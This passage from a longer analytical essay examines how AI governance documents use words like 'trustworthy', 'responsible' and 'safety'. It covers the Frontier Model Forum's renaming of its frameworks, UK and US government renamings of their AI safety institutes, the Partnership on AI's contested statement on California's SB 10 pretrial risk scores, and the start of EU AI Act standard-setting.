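Jobin and colleagues mainly compared principles, while *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), by Daniel Schiff, Jason Borenstein and colleagues, compared the types of organisation that wrote the documents. They examined 112 documents from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019, and recorded which of 25 ethical topics each one covered and in how much depth. Governments and non-profits covered more topics than companies did, engaged more with law and regulation, and let more people take part in the drafting. Schiff and colleagues thought the gap might reflect different beliefs about what an organisation is responsible for, or a tension between social and economic goals.

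The pattern fits the critics' explanation but is weak evidence for it. Longer documents tend to cover more topics, and a national strategy is usually much longer than a company's list of principles. Governments also make laws, so they would be expected to write about them. Comparing companies with non-profits is more useful, since neither can legislate. But a study that classifies organisations by legal form would count the Partnership on AI as a non-profit, although companies supply about half of its revenue. It therefore can't isolate the effect of company money on a membership-funded body.

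Both collections also stop in 2019, before ChatGPT, the EU's AI Act and the first frontier AI frameworks, so their counts describe how organisations wrote about AI when almost no law was aimed at it. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) later reviewed 200 documents and found 17 recurring principles. It put reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness into a single category, which makes sense for a broad survey but would hide cases where one of these words replaced another, as happened in 2025.

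Counting how often a principle appears also doesn't measure how much a company gives up by adopting it. Suppose one company's principles mention accountability five times, while another's mention it once, in the sentence "The regulator may inspect our test records on any working day." The first company scores higher even though the second has given up far more.

### "Trustworthy"

"Trustworthy" became the EU's label for good AI in 2019, when an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, criticized the phrase that year in an essay called *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He argued that machines cannot be trustworthy because only people can, and that industry had invented the idea of trustworthy AI as a marketing story.

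The objection to the phrase "trustworthy AI" draws on a philosophical distinction between trust and reliance. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) points out that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. Someone whose alarm clock fails is annoyed, but if a friend forgets a promise to wake her, she may feel let down because she was counting on the friend's goodwill. On this view, software is reliable or unreliable, and the company that made or deployed it is what can betray a user. The phrase "trustworthy AI" directs attention to the product, so readers may forget to ask whether the company deserves trust.

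Defenders of the word have two replies. The expert group wrote that trustworthiness had to extend to all the people and processes around a system, which concedes much of Metzinger's point. Standards writers have also given the word a technical meaning, with ISO and IEC defining trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. A bridge could meet that definition without having any goodwill. But the strength of the definition depends on how expectations are checked. If only the company checks, calling its product trustworthy means little more than that the company is satisfied with it.

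The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that it treats a system as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they conclude that the EU's idea of trust is too simple and that the EU is overselling what its law can achieve.

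A system's risk can be judged acceptable even when people have good reason not to trust the organisation using it. In a hypothetical case, a city office uses software to detect benefit fraud, and the software wrongly flags two in every hundred honest claimants. The supplier judges that rate acceptable, and the system passes its assessment. A claimant whose payments have stopped will judge the office by how quickly it corrects the mistake, and if it ignores her appeal, she has good reason not to trust it. People may also trust a system too much because it has passed an assessment. Laux and colleagues warn of this kind of mismatch between the trust people feel and the trust a system deserves.

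Their criticism is of a public law, which was not funded by membership fees, so "trust" can be used vaguely without company funding. The word also has more force in the Act than in a company's brochure, because the Act attaches requirements and fines to it.

### "Responsible"

People are normally responsible *for* something and *to* somebody. "Responsible AI" specifies neither, so "responsible" describes only a quality of the actor, much like "careful" or "decent". "Regulated" implies that a company owes someone else an enforceable duty. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that one party's duty always corresponds to another party's claim, but a company that promises to develop AI responsibly gives nobody a claim.

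Jobin and colleagues found that the documents they reviewed often referred to "responsible AI" but rarely defined responsibility. The documents variously assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry.

The joint launch text of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic (2023) and the other founders published in July 2023, uses "responsible", "responsibly" and "responsibility" 15 times in three pages. Thirteen of these describe a way of working, as in "safe and responsible development". One is part of "responsible disclosure", a cybersecurity term for reporting a flaw privately before making it public. Only one states a duty. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that companies creating AI have a responsibility to ensure that it is safe, secure and under human control, but he did not say to whom they owe it. Google also used the word in the subtitle of its own copy,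 Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, which reads "A new partnership to promote responsible AI".

The founders could hardly have called their work "regulated", because in July 2023 no American law specifically governed frontier models. The word "responsible" is also useful for describing conduct that no statute requires. But the founders could have written that they would support a law requiring tests before release, or said who could complain if a member fell short. The text is soft compared with those alternatives, though it promised slightly more than the law required at the time.

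### Vague words that opponents can share

Vague words can be defended because they let people who disagree keep working together. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They argued that people who worry mainly about present harms, such as biased decisions, and people who worry mainly about future systems that could cause a catastrophe could support many of the same policies without first settling their disagreement. The term "AI safety" can help bring such people together. A civil rights lawyer and a virologist may both come to a meeting on "AI safety", while a draft ban on one kind of model might interest only one of them.

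The defence works better for shared policies than for shared slogans. Sunstein was mostly concerned with agreements that settle a concrete result and leave the reasons open. AI principles usually settle the abstract word and leave the result open, so each signatory can carry on as before. A vague word becomes useful to outsiders when somebody later defines it, as American courts did with "restraint of trade".

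The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compared the points at which six member companies would treat a model as dangerously helpful to someone making a biological weapon. All six described that help with a qualifier such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledged that this left each developer to judge how much help was too much and made companies hard to compare. It suggested that a shared definition of "significant" might be useful. Some members had already made their wording more specific by naming a baseline. Anthropic compared a model's help with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI with the tools available in 2021.

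A membership-funded body openly criticised the vagueness of its own members' texts, which would not be expected if their funding simply bought its silence. But it set no date for a shared definition, and no title on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page in September 2026 was devoted to the question.

### The Forum drops "safety" from its frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum used to call its members' plans for severe risks "frontier AI safety frameworks". In November 2024 it published a brief called *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. On 22 April 2025 it introduced a series of technical reports titled "Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" and shortened the term to "FAISFs". The first report in the series was *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

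The Frontier Model Forum dropped the word "safety" from the title of its series on frontier AI frameworks at some point between 22 April and 18 June 2025. The biosafety brief of 12 May used both "frontier AI safety frameworks" and "frontier AI frameworks". The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published on 18 June, used the new series title, but a box on its first page still described a series on "frontier AI safety frameworks". In the Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), dated 4 August, the box matched the new title.

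The Frontier Model Forum has removed the word "safety" from some of its material but not all of it. Its site menu listed a workstream on "Safety Frameworks" in June 2025, and by April 2026 the menu had "Frontier Frameworks" instead. The Forum's annual report drops "Safety" from the titles of two older briefs, but their web addresses still contain the word and the publications page keeps the old titles. The *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page also still uses "safety frameworks" in its description. Neither the annual report nor the workstream page gives a reason for the change.

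By a rough count from its publications page, the Forum published 12 issue briefs and technical reports from October 2023 to 12 May 2025, and seven had "safety" or "biosafety" in the title. None of the 11 it published between then and the end of July 2026 had either word in the title.

The word "safety" may have disappeared from the titles of the Forum's briefs partly because their subjects changed. Several of the early briefs were about "safety evaluations", while the later ones cover topics such as AI agents, cyber risks and the copying of models. The Forum also kept using the word elsewhere, for instance in the name of its AI Safety Fund. Counting words in titles can show roughly when a word disappeared, but not why the drafters took it out or whether any developer tested a model differently afterwards.

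The Forum also changed how it describes its purpose. The table compares the launch text with the mission page in September 2024 and September 2026.

| | July 2023 | September 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "ensuring safe and responsible development of frontier AI models" | "advancing the safe development and deployment of frontier AI systems" | "advancing frontier AI safety and security" |
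| Research | Safety research that would enable "independent, standardized evaluations" | "independent research and science" | "the science" of safety and security |
| Risks | "a wide range of potential risks" | Risks to public safety and critical infrastructure | Significant risks to public safety and security, including weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyber threats |
| What AI should be | Developed and deployed "responsibly" | "safe and responsible" | "safe, secure, and beneficial" |

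"Responsible" no longer appears on the Forum's mission page, which now uses "safety and security" seven times. In his *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, Chris Meserole wrote that the Forum had pursued "safety and security" as its single mission since its founding. The launch text does not use that phrase, though Smith's quotation in it comes close.

None of the three versions is binding, so obligation did not weaken. The current page is more precise because it names particular dangers, but it is also narrower, and it offers less to readers concerned about discrimination or misinformation than the launch text's "wide range" did. The wording also changed from "ensuring", which names a result, to "advancing", which promises an effort, although the Forum still says it seeks to ensure the safety of the most advanced systems.

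The Forum probably did not drop "independent" from its research aim deliberately, or at least did not apply the change consistently, because its home page lists "science and independent research" among its core mandates. The omission therefore matters less than a deliberate one would. The home page also retains a sentence about responsible development, but it words one objective from 2023 differently. The founders wanted to share knowledge about "trust and safety risks", a phrase that technology companies use for abuse, harassment and harmful content, whereas the Forum now wants to work on "public safety and security risks".

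### Governments dropped the word too

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office and, on the same day, an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy.

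Ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (Fortune, 2025). Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start. According to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was deeply concerned. The institute's work could stay the same without a focus on bias only if it had done little work on bias before. Some older worries remained under the narrower name. A ministerial statement of 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

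The American change was more openly political. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models*, Will Knight's March 2025 article in *WIRED*, reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had sent new terms to members of the AI Safety Institute's research consortium. The terms no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, and they included a request to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* noted that Vice President JD Vance had made a similar case at the Paris summit in February.

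The consortium kept its old name for another year, until NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026 and said it would focus on AI innovation and adoption. The National (2026) reported that NIST considered the change necessary to carry out President Trump's AI action plan, and FedScoop traced the change to a recommendation in that plan. Existing members do not have to reapply but must sign an amendment accepting the changes, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026).

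Some of the work continued after the words were dropped. One of the consortium's six task groups deals with chemical and biological security, and another with bias and other limitations of generative AI. The second group's title doesn't make clear whether "bias" means discrimination, political slant or both. A search for "fairness" or "safety" in these documents would suggest a retreat and miss the task groups, but the task groups alone don't show the new instruction about ideology.

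### Why the Forum might have changed its wording

The dates suggest that politics may have influenced the Forum, which, like any organisation that wants to advise governments, has a reason to use their vocabulary. It had been a founding member of the American consortium since February 2024, so it was among the members that received the rewritten terms in March 2025. The institute and the Forum's series both lost "Safety" from their names within the same eight weeks, the institute on 3 June.

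However, the Forum had begun to pair "safety" with "security" before either government changed its names. In September 2024, it already asked for a "commitment to AI safety and security" on its membership page. The Forum may also have chosen the term "frontier AI framework" because a neutral term fits all six members' frameworks better. Only Amazon's and Google's have "Safety" in their titles. The others are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

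The word changed between September 2024 and mid-2025, but the Forum's six member companies stayed the same, so member funding explains the timing poorly. The members' wishes may have shifted with the political climate, but deciding between these explanations would require drafts, emails or testimony from the people who edited the series.

The renaming may also matter less than the wording of the commitments. In the November 2024 brief, the Forum treated a commitment to restrict development and deployment of a model that crosses a threshold without effective safeguards as a key part of any framework. In the June 2025 report, it described thresholds at which work on a model "may be paused". That wording is weaker, but the brief recommends what a framework should include, while the report surveys what companies have written. The report also says elsewhere that thresholds help to determine when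 developers "should pause or otherwise restrict" their work.

In its November brief, the Forum used "as appropriate", "if appropriate" or "where appropriate" nine times in its own recommendations. One of these hedges concerns the factors that might define a risk threshold, where the science is unsettled. The other eight concern telling outsiders about the work, arranging oversight, or revising the framework, which are procedural matters that scientific uncertainty is not a good reason to hedge.

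The Forum gave a reason for some of this caution. Published test details can help an attacker, and test questions lose their value once they leak into a model's training data. Six months earlier, governments had accepted a similar qualification in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies made these pledges at the Seoul summit, and the text called for input from home governments "as appropriate". But the danger of leaks does not explain why a company should decide for itself whether outside oversight is appropriate, or whether to describe how it changes its own rules. These hedges all date from when the Forum still had "Safety" in the title.

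## The Partnership on AI and its statement on pretrial risk scores

The Frontier Model Forum keeps its drafts private, so outsiders cannot tell who put "where appropriate" into its briefs. More is known about the Partnership on AI's statement on a California law about who stays in jail before trial, because Rodrigo Ochigame published internal emails about it in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame had worked for 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership.

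### Senate Bill 10

People arrested in California often have to pay bail to go home before trial, and those who cannot pay may stay in jail. In August 2018 Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), a law to abolish cash bail. According to KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* (2020), the law replaced cash bail with risk assessments that would advise judges, who would make the final decision.

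A risk assessment tool is a statistical model, usually much simpler than a modern AI system. It takes facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal record, and uses other people's histories to predict how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The court sees a score, or a label such as "high risk".

Supporters hoped the tools would keep fewer people in jail. Human Rights Watch's *California's New Money Bail Reform Won't Actually Reform Unjust System* (2018) argued that it is wrong to jail people because others with similar characteristics have failed in the past, and that police bias would carry over into the scores. The American Civil Liberties Union also turned against the bill. In ACLU of Southern California's *ACLU of California Changes Position to Oppose Bail Reform Legislation*, the directors of the organization's three California affiliates said the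 amended bill was not guaranteed to substantially reduce pretrial detention.

Much of the later argument over wording was about whether anyone could repair the tools. Some of their faults look repairable. The Partnership's April 2019 *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* cites research on a tool with five risk levels. Only 35% of the defendants at the highest level missed court or faced a new arrest before trial, although a judge might assume that the top fifth of a scale means a risk above 80%. Clearer labels and some training would help judges avoid that mistake.

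Other faults would remain with any amount of good data. Koepke points out in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* that when two groups have different rates of rearrest, a score cannot treat them equally on every measure of error.

An invented example shows why. A tool scores 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, and the police will rearrest 400 people in group A and 200 in group B. The tool treats the groups alike on two measures. In each group, it labels three-quarters of the people who will be rearrested "high risk", and 60% of everyone it labels "high risk" is rearrested.

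| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "high risk" | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, rearrested | 300 | 150 |
| Of these, not rearrested | 200 | 100 |
| All defendants not rearrested | 600 | 800 |
| Share of them wrongly labelled | 33% | 12.5% |

A person in group A who would have stayed out of trouble is more than twice as likely to get the "high risk" label as a similar person in the other group. Closing that gap would open another one, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. The rearrest figures also partly reflect where the police make arrests. A statement that asks for better data addresses only part of this problem.

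### The draft and the emails

SB 10 instructed the Judicial Council of California, which makes rules for the state's courts, to address "implicit bias" in the tools. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked its academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council, writing that they saw "room to impact this legislation". Seven months earlier, the Partnership's executive director had described the organization to a committee of Congress as merely a resource for policymakers. Ochigame contrasts that description with the staff's request, though he accepts that such work may not legally count as lobbying.

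Ochigame and three Media Lab colleagues objected in December. One colleague wrote to Joichi Ito, the lab's director, and others that the draft seemed to "validate" the tools by presenting the issue as a technical problem that better data sets could solve. Another called the statement "weak" and said it risked legitimizing industry-led regulation. A third was alarmed by the Partnership's criminal justice work in general and wrote that no non-profit, including MIT and the ACLU, had any power there.

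The group urged Ito to leave the Partnership. One member proposed giving the money the lab spent on supporting the Partnership to organisations doing more substantial work on the subject. They thought this would not require any technology company's consent, because foundations and individual donors financed Ito's ethics fund. But two of the largest donors had made their fortunes in technology, and one of them sat on Microsoft's board.

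Ito agreed with part of the criticism. David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, had suggested a self-regulator for search and social media firms, modeled on the securities industry's FINRA. Ito replied that civil society was not well represented in industry groups. He wrote of the Partnership, "they water down stuff we try to say", referring to the lab's warnings against unreliable algorithms, and gave bail risk scores as his example.

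Ito knew the Partnership from the inside and had little reason to flatter it in a private email. But his "they" could mean the staff, the companies or the whole membership. "Watering down" also implies that somebody had proposed stronger wording, and Ochigame quotes no such proposal from the Media Lab. Ito wrote around December 2018, about four months before the Partnership published its full report, so he cannot have been judging that report. Siegel was also a potential funder, and Ochigame says Ito tended to voice moral concerns to him in a friendly way.

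In January 2019 Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair and a co-founder of DeepMind, discussed with the Media Lab group how "AI ethics" had become a "whitewashing" effort. Both said their intentions had been better at the start. In a message before the meeting, Ito had explained that the Partnership was "taking the trajectory that these things take". The Media Lab remained a member of the Partnership.

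In response to the complaints, the staff added a sentence to the final version noting that many experts, inside and outside the Partnership, thought it could never be just to jail someone on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession".

He does not reproduce the full statement. The Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), the press release for the April report, contains almost word for word both the sentence he quotes and his list of the topics the statement covered. His "final version" may therefore be that release, not a separate letter to the Judicial Council.

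### Four texts on the same scale

A grassroots coalition that included Black Lives Matter and the prison-abolition group Critical Resistance had already made a much simpler demand: "A person's freedom should not be reduced to an algorithm." It argued that no tool could account for bias because police records reflect racial disparities.

The table rates the coalition's position and three Partnership texts by obligation, precision and delegation. The ratings cover each text's requests to courts and legislators, because none of the texts binds a member company.

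| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassroots coalition | Strong; courts should not use the tools | High; anyone can see whether a court uses a score | None |
| Partnership draft, late 2018 | Apparently weak; accepts the tools if the data improve | Unknown; only a critic's description is public | Unknown |
| Sentence added after criticism | Weak; "many experts further suggest" | High on one point: no jail on a score alone, without a hearing | A judge decides each case, but nobody oversees the tool |
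| Report, April 2019 | Mixed; "must" in the requirements, but stopping use is only "one approach" | Fairly high, though without numerical limits | Fairly high; an independent body oversees audits |

Every Partnership text is weaker than what the coalition demanded. But if the Media Lab described the draft fairly, the emails show that the wording became stronger than the draft after members complained. The emails are the best-known leak about a company-funded AI body, and they contain no example of a strong clause being weakened, only Ito's general remark that this happened.

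The added sentence looks less significant beside what officials had already drafted. Under the council's proposed rules, courts "must not use the risk score as the sole basis to detain" someone unless SB 10 required it. Koepke notes that the foundation behind one of the most popular tools also told courts to hold a hearing before detaining anyone. The Partnership's sentence added only a rejection of SB 10's exceptions, and the Partnership attributed that view to "many experts" without adopting it.

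The Partnership asked for much more in its April report, which set out ten "largely unfulfilled" requirements for using the tools. A tool should predict missed court dates and rearrest separately, because the two call for different responses, and it should state how uncertain each prediction is. Governments "must not" use tools whose makers invoke trade secrets to keep them closed. Defendants should be able to see and contest the information behind a score, and an independent body that includes public defenders and people who have been in prison should oversee regular audits.

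The Partnership also wrote that the tools "should not be used alone" to detain people, though it accepted that they might reasonably speed up releases. It did not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten points. A government that followed the report would therefore have had to stop using the tools to detain people for at least some years, whereas the coalition wanted governments to stop permanently.

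The report set no condition under which its requirements would become a ban. The Partnership offered two options, either to stop using the tools for detention until someone showed that they worked or to try to improve them. It also reported that many members worried officials would set standards "with the aim of being easy to meet". The Partnership later suggested, in comments to the US standards agency NIST, that the time might be right for standards on specific high-stakes uses of AI, and gave these tools as an example.

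### Civil rights groups also wrote conditions

The phrase "minimum requirements for responsible deployment" doesn't necessarily reflect the Partnership's company funding. *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a 2018 statement by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, also gives conditions for tools that its signatories did not want courts to use. Its more than 100 signatories included the NAACP, the ACLU and a research group at MIT. The ACLU, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Data & Society and the Electronic Frontier Foundation all signed it and were also members of the Partnership at some point.

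The civil rights groups put their rejection first, and their conditions are stricter than the Partnership's. They say a tool must never recommend detention. They also say that if an independent audit does not find that a tool has measurably reduced the number of people jailed before trial, the court should withdraw it until it is recalibrated. Nothing in the Partnership's report is quite as strict as this second condition, which includes a test, an outside checker and a consequence.

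Koepke's comments to the Judicial Council, on behalf of Upturn, the AI Now Institute and several civil rights organisations, are also more precise than the Partnership's texts. The council wanted judges to give a score "significant weight", and Koepke objected that the phrase could mean almost anything. He asked the council to delete some permitted uses and limit the tools to deciding whom to release and what support they need.

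These comparisons are fairer to the Partnership than the one with the grassroots coalition, because their drafters also expected courts to use the tools regardless of advice. They suggest that company money had little to do with the statement's conditional form but may have had something to do with its missing consequences. The comparisons are imperfect, because Upturn was itself a member of the Partnership and Ochigame reports that AI Now had received money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. Civil rights groups also write for a cause, while the Partnership was trying to speak for AI researchers in general.

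*Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, by Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle, was the kind of text that Ochigame and his colleagues had wanted. It presented a statement by 27 researchers who said that the problems "cannot be resolved with technical fixes" and recommended other reforms. Two directors of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center were among the signatories, according to the center's notice of the statement (2019). The Partnership's current list of partners includes both the center and the Media Lab, where the three researchers published their text. Membership evidently did not stop people at these institutions from taking a firmer line under their own names.

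### Did the companies want mild wording?

Ochigame distinguishes three ways the law can treat a controversial technology. It can impose no rules, leaving only voluntary "ethical principles" and "responsible practices"; it can require moderate technical adjustments that do little harm to profits; or it can restrict or ban the technology. He argues that technology companies accept the first two but oppose bans, and that the largest may even prefer mild regulation to none because they can afford the staff to comply with it.

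His main example is facial recognition. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville passed strict bans on it in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied for a law requiring tests for bias, most notably in Washington state. The Partnership's approach to risk scores resembles Microsoft's because it asks for better tools and leaves open whether anybody should use them.

The commercial explanation has a weakness. Ochigame himself notes that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions, because the technology was too controversial and the market too small. He mentions this to explain why the concession about hearings came easily. But if a ban would have cost the companies nothing, their profits don't explain why the draft didn't call for one.

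The member companies may have worried about precedent. If biased police data makes a bail tool unacceptable, the same reasoning counts against predictive policing and perhaps facial recognition, which some members did sell. Quartz's *Major tech companies want to remain anonymous while criticizing the automation* reported that IBM was helping police in Lancaster, California, decide where to deploy officers, and had tested software for juvenile court cases with a judge in Ohio. So the members had some stake in criminal justice, even though they didn't sell bail scores. None of the emails Ochigame quotes shows a company raising this concern, or commenting on the draft at all.

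The Partnership's neutrality on facial recognition fits the commercial explanation better. By October 2020 it had published an educational resource on the technology but, according to VentureBeat (2020), had taken no position on whether anyone should use it. Amazon and Microsoft were among the technology's best-known vendors. In the same period the Partnership opposed an algorithm that the federal Bureau of Prisons used to choose prisoners for early release during the pandemic. The Partnership's largest funders sold facial recognition but not the tools it spoke out against.

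These are only a few topics, and they differ in other ways. The bail report was a response to a pending law. On facial recognition, the members included both vendors and leaders of campaigns for bans, so a common position was unlikely.

### The case that the disagreement was real

Peter Eckersley, who helped to convene the group behind the April report, says in *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* that the participants could not agree on whether it would ever be right to use such systems, but did agree on what a system would need to be appropriate. Alice Xiang, a researcher on the Partnership's staff, described the same split in VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI*. Some members thought nobody could ever remove historical bias from the data, while others thought an algorithm could do better than biased judges.

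Between 30 and 40 partner organisations helped to write or edit the report. That many drafters looking for common ground would probably put the requirements they agreed on in the main text and mention total rejection of the tools only in a sentence about what "many experts" think. A body with no company money could easily have reached the same compromise. The report is also quite open about the disagreement. In it, the Partnership said that legislators should, where they could, compare the tools with other possible reforms and not only with the present system. Comparing them with other reforms favours critics.

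Readers saw the report as severe. Bloomberg's *Major Tech Firms Come Out Against Police Use of AI Algorithms* treated it as a rejection by the industry. Koepke, speaking for Upturn in the Partnership's press release, said that to his organisation's knowledge no US jurisdiction was close to meeting the ten requirements. He had criticised the council's rules in detail four months earlier, so his support has some significance.

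Arnold Ventures, which had funded a leading tool, the Public Safety Assessment, also liked the report. Four days after publication, its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) agreed with the report's list of principles. Arnold Ventures had published the assessment's factors and formula, so the rule against secret tools would have hurt proprietary competitors more. The statement suggests that a supporter of risk scores could accept the requirements as a way to improve the scores, which is roughly what the Media Lab researchers had feared.

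Bloomberg's headline also overstated the companies' part. Of the large technology companies behind the Partnership, only Microsoft publicly supported the report, and DeepMind, Google and IBM declined to tell Quartz why they had not. Microsoft contributed only a remark by a resident at its research arm about the need for guidelines on "safe, responsible, and fair use". The Partnership works under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Its recommendations do not bind members, so a company could work on a bail algorithm even though the Partnership had condemned them.

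That secrecy limits what anyone can learn from the leak. To test whether company money softened the draft, a researcher would need the companies' comments on it and the staff's reasons for accepting or refusing them. The emails come from the side that lost the argument, in a single dispute that is public because one participant was unhappy enough to write about it. They show that academic members thought the draft was weak, that their director privately agreed about the Partnership in general, and that the staff then added a sentence. They would not record any clause that staff left out in advance.

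### What became of the bill

SB 10 never took effect. The bail bond industry, which the law would have put out of business, paid for a campaign to hold a referendum, and in January 2019 the state suspended the law until the vote. On 3 November 2020 Californians rejected the law by 56.41% to 43.59%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Elimination of Cash Bail Referendum (2020)*, and cash bail stayed.

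Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Opposes California Proposition 25* (2020) lists public defenders and community groups that, like the bail industry, urged voters to repeal the law. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 25, which would have abolished California’s cash bail system, is rejected* (2020) reports that after the vote, two leaders of a "No" committee said they had warned their communities that the law would "automate racial profiling". Other reformers supported the law, so voters had no single civil rights position to follow. Because the bail industry's money and several activist campaigns were also at work, nobody can credit the result to the Partnership's wording.

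Courts kept using the tools after the law was gone. Courthouse News describes a compromise that the legislature passed in 2019, SB 36, which requires the tools to be reviewed for bias every three years and the Judicial Council to publish the findings. This is a milder version of the audits that the Partnership had asked for. In 2025 the Judicial Council of California told a state senator that courts currently use pretrial risk assessment tools, and its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) opposed a bill on automated decisions partly because the bill would remove that option.

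The courts had therefore not given up the tools, which was the Partnership's stricter option. The case offers little evidence about company conduct, because the large member companies did not sell the tools and would have had nothing to stop doing even if the wording had been stronger.

### Access Now leaves

Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, about a year after joining. It left partly because it thought the role of civil society was shrinking and companies had not changed their attitudes. In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, it also wrote that the members' "radically differing views" had led to publications that were not useful to it. Access Now wanted red lines, including an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, instead of an approach based on ethics or risk management. It recognised that the Partnership's publications could not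 match its positions.

That last admission supports the Partnership's defenders as well as its critics. An organisation that seeks common ground between Amazon and Access Now will not produce Access Now's policy, even if every participant is sincere. This defence works less well against the complaint about company attitudes, because dialogue with companies is worth a human rights group's time only if the companies sometimes change what they do.

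Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had been doing programme work for only two years. She said corporate members had already made some incremental choices because of their involvement. Her examples included Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes, and fairness work that had influenced how companies handled the issue internally. She declined to name the companies or organisations involved in the fairness work, so outsiders cannot check this claim. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most impact and is not always in the best position to take a stance.

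Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales of facial recognition to US police that June, during nationwide protests. Lyons did not credit the Partnership with this. The protests are the more obvious cause, although private discussions among members could have contributed.

The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had all led or supported campaigns to ban facial recognition, and VentureBeat still listed them as members when Access Now left. The Partnership on AI named many civil society partners in its report on 2025, including the ACLU, AI Now, Article 19, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Data & Society, Upturn and WITNESS. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but are not on that list. The list doesn't include departure dates or reasons, and an organisation may leave because of a dispute,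 a budget cut or a change of priorities.

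## Company influence on the European AI standards

Companies employ many of the people who draft the EU's technical standards for AI. Following these standards is voluntary, but the EU attaches a legal advantage to some of them, and a company that does not use those has more to prove to a regulator. Weak wording in the standards could therefore lower the protection that a law gives people. A weak brief from the Frontier Model Forum cannot do this, and a company could ignore everything the Partnership on AI wrote about risk scores without having to explain why to anyone.

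### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. A provider must manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data, let people oversee it and run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. The Act describes these duties in general terms. Under Article 9, for instance, the provider must reduce the system's risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but the Act does not define how much risk that is. Standards writers are supposed to turn such terms into steps that a company can carry out and an inspector can check.

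Since 1985, EU legislators have set out essential requirements and left standards organisations to supply the technical detail, such as how easily a toy's fabric may burn. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes two researchers who say the AI Act is the first law under which companies will use harmonised standards to show respect for fundamental rights. Protection from discrimination has no equivalent of a burn test, so the people drafting the standards have to make more of the decisions themselves.

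The European Commission described the seven steps of the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission sends a standards organisation a formal request. It first asked for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced that request with an amended one in 2025.
2. The organisation accepts the request and gives the work to a committee. CEN and CENELEC gave it to Joint Technical Committee 21, known as JTC 21, which they had set up in June 2021.
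3. National standards bodies nominate experts, who write drafts in five working groups and settle disagreements by consensus.
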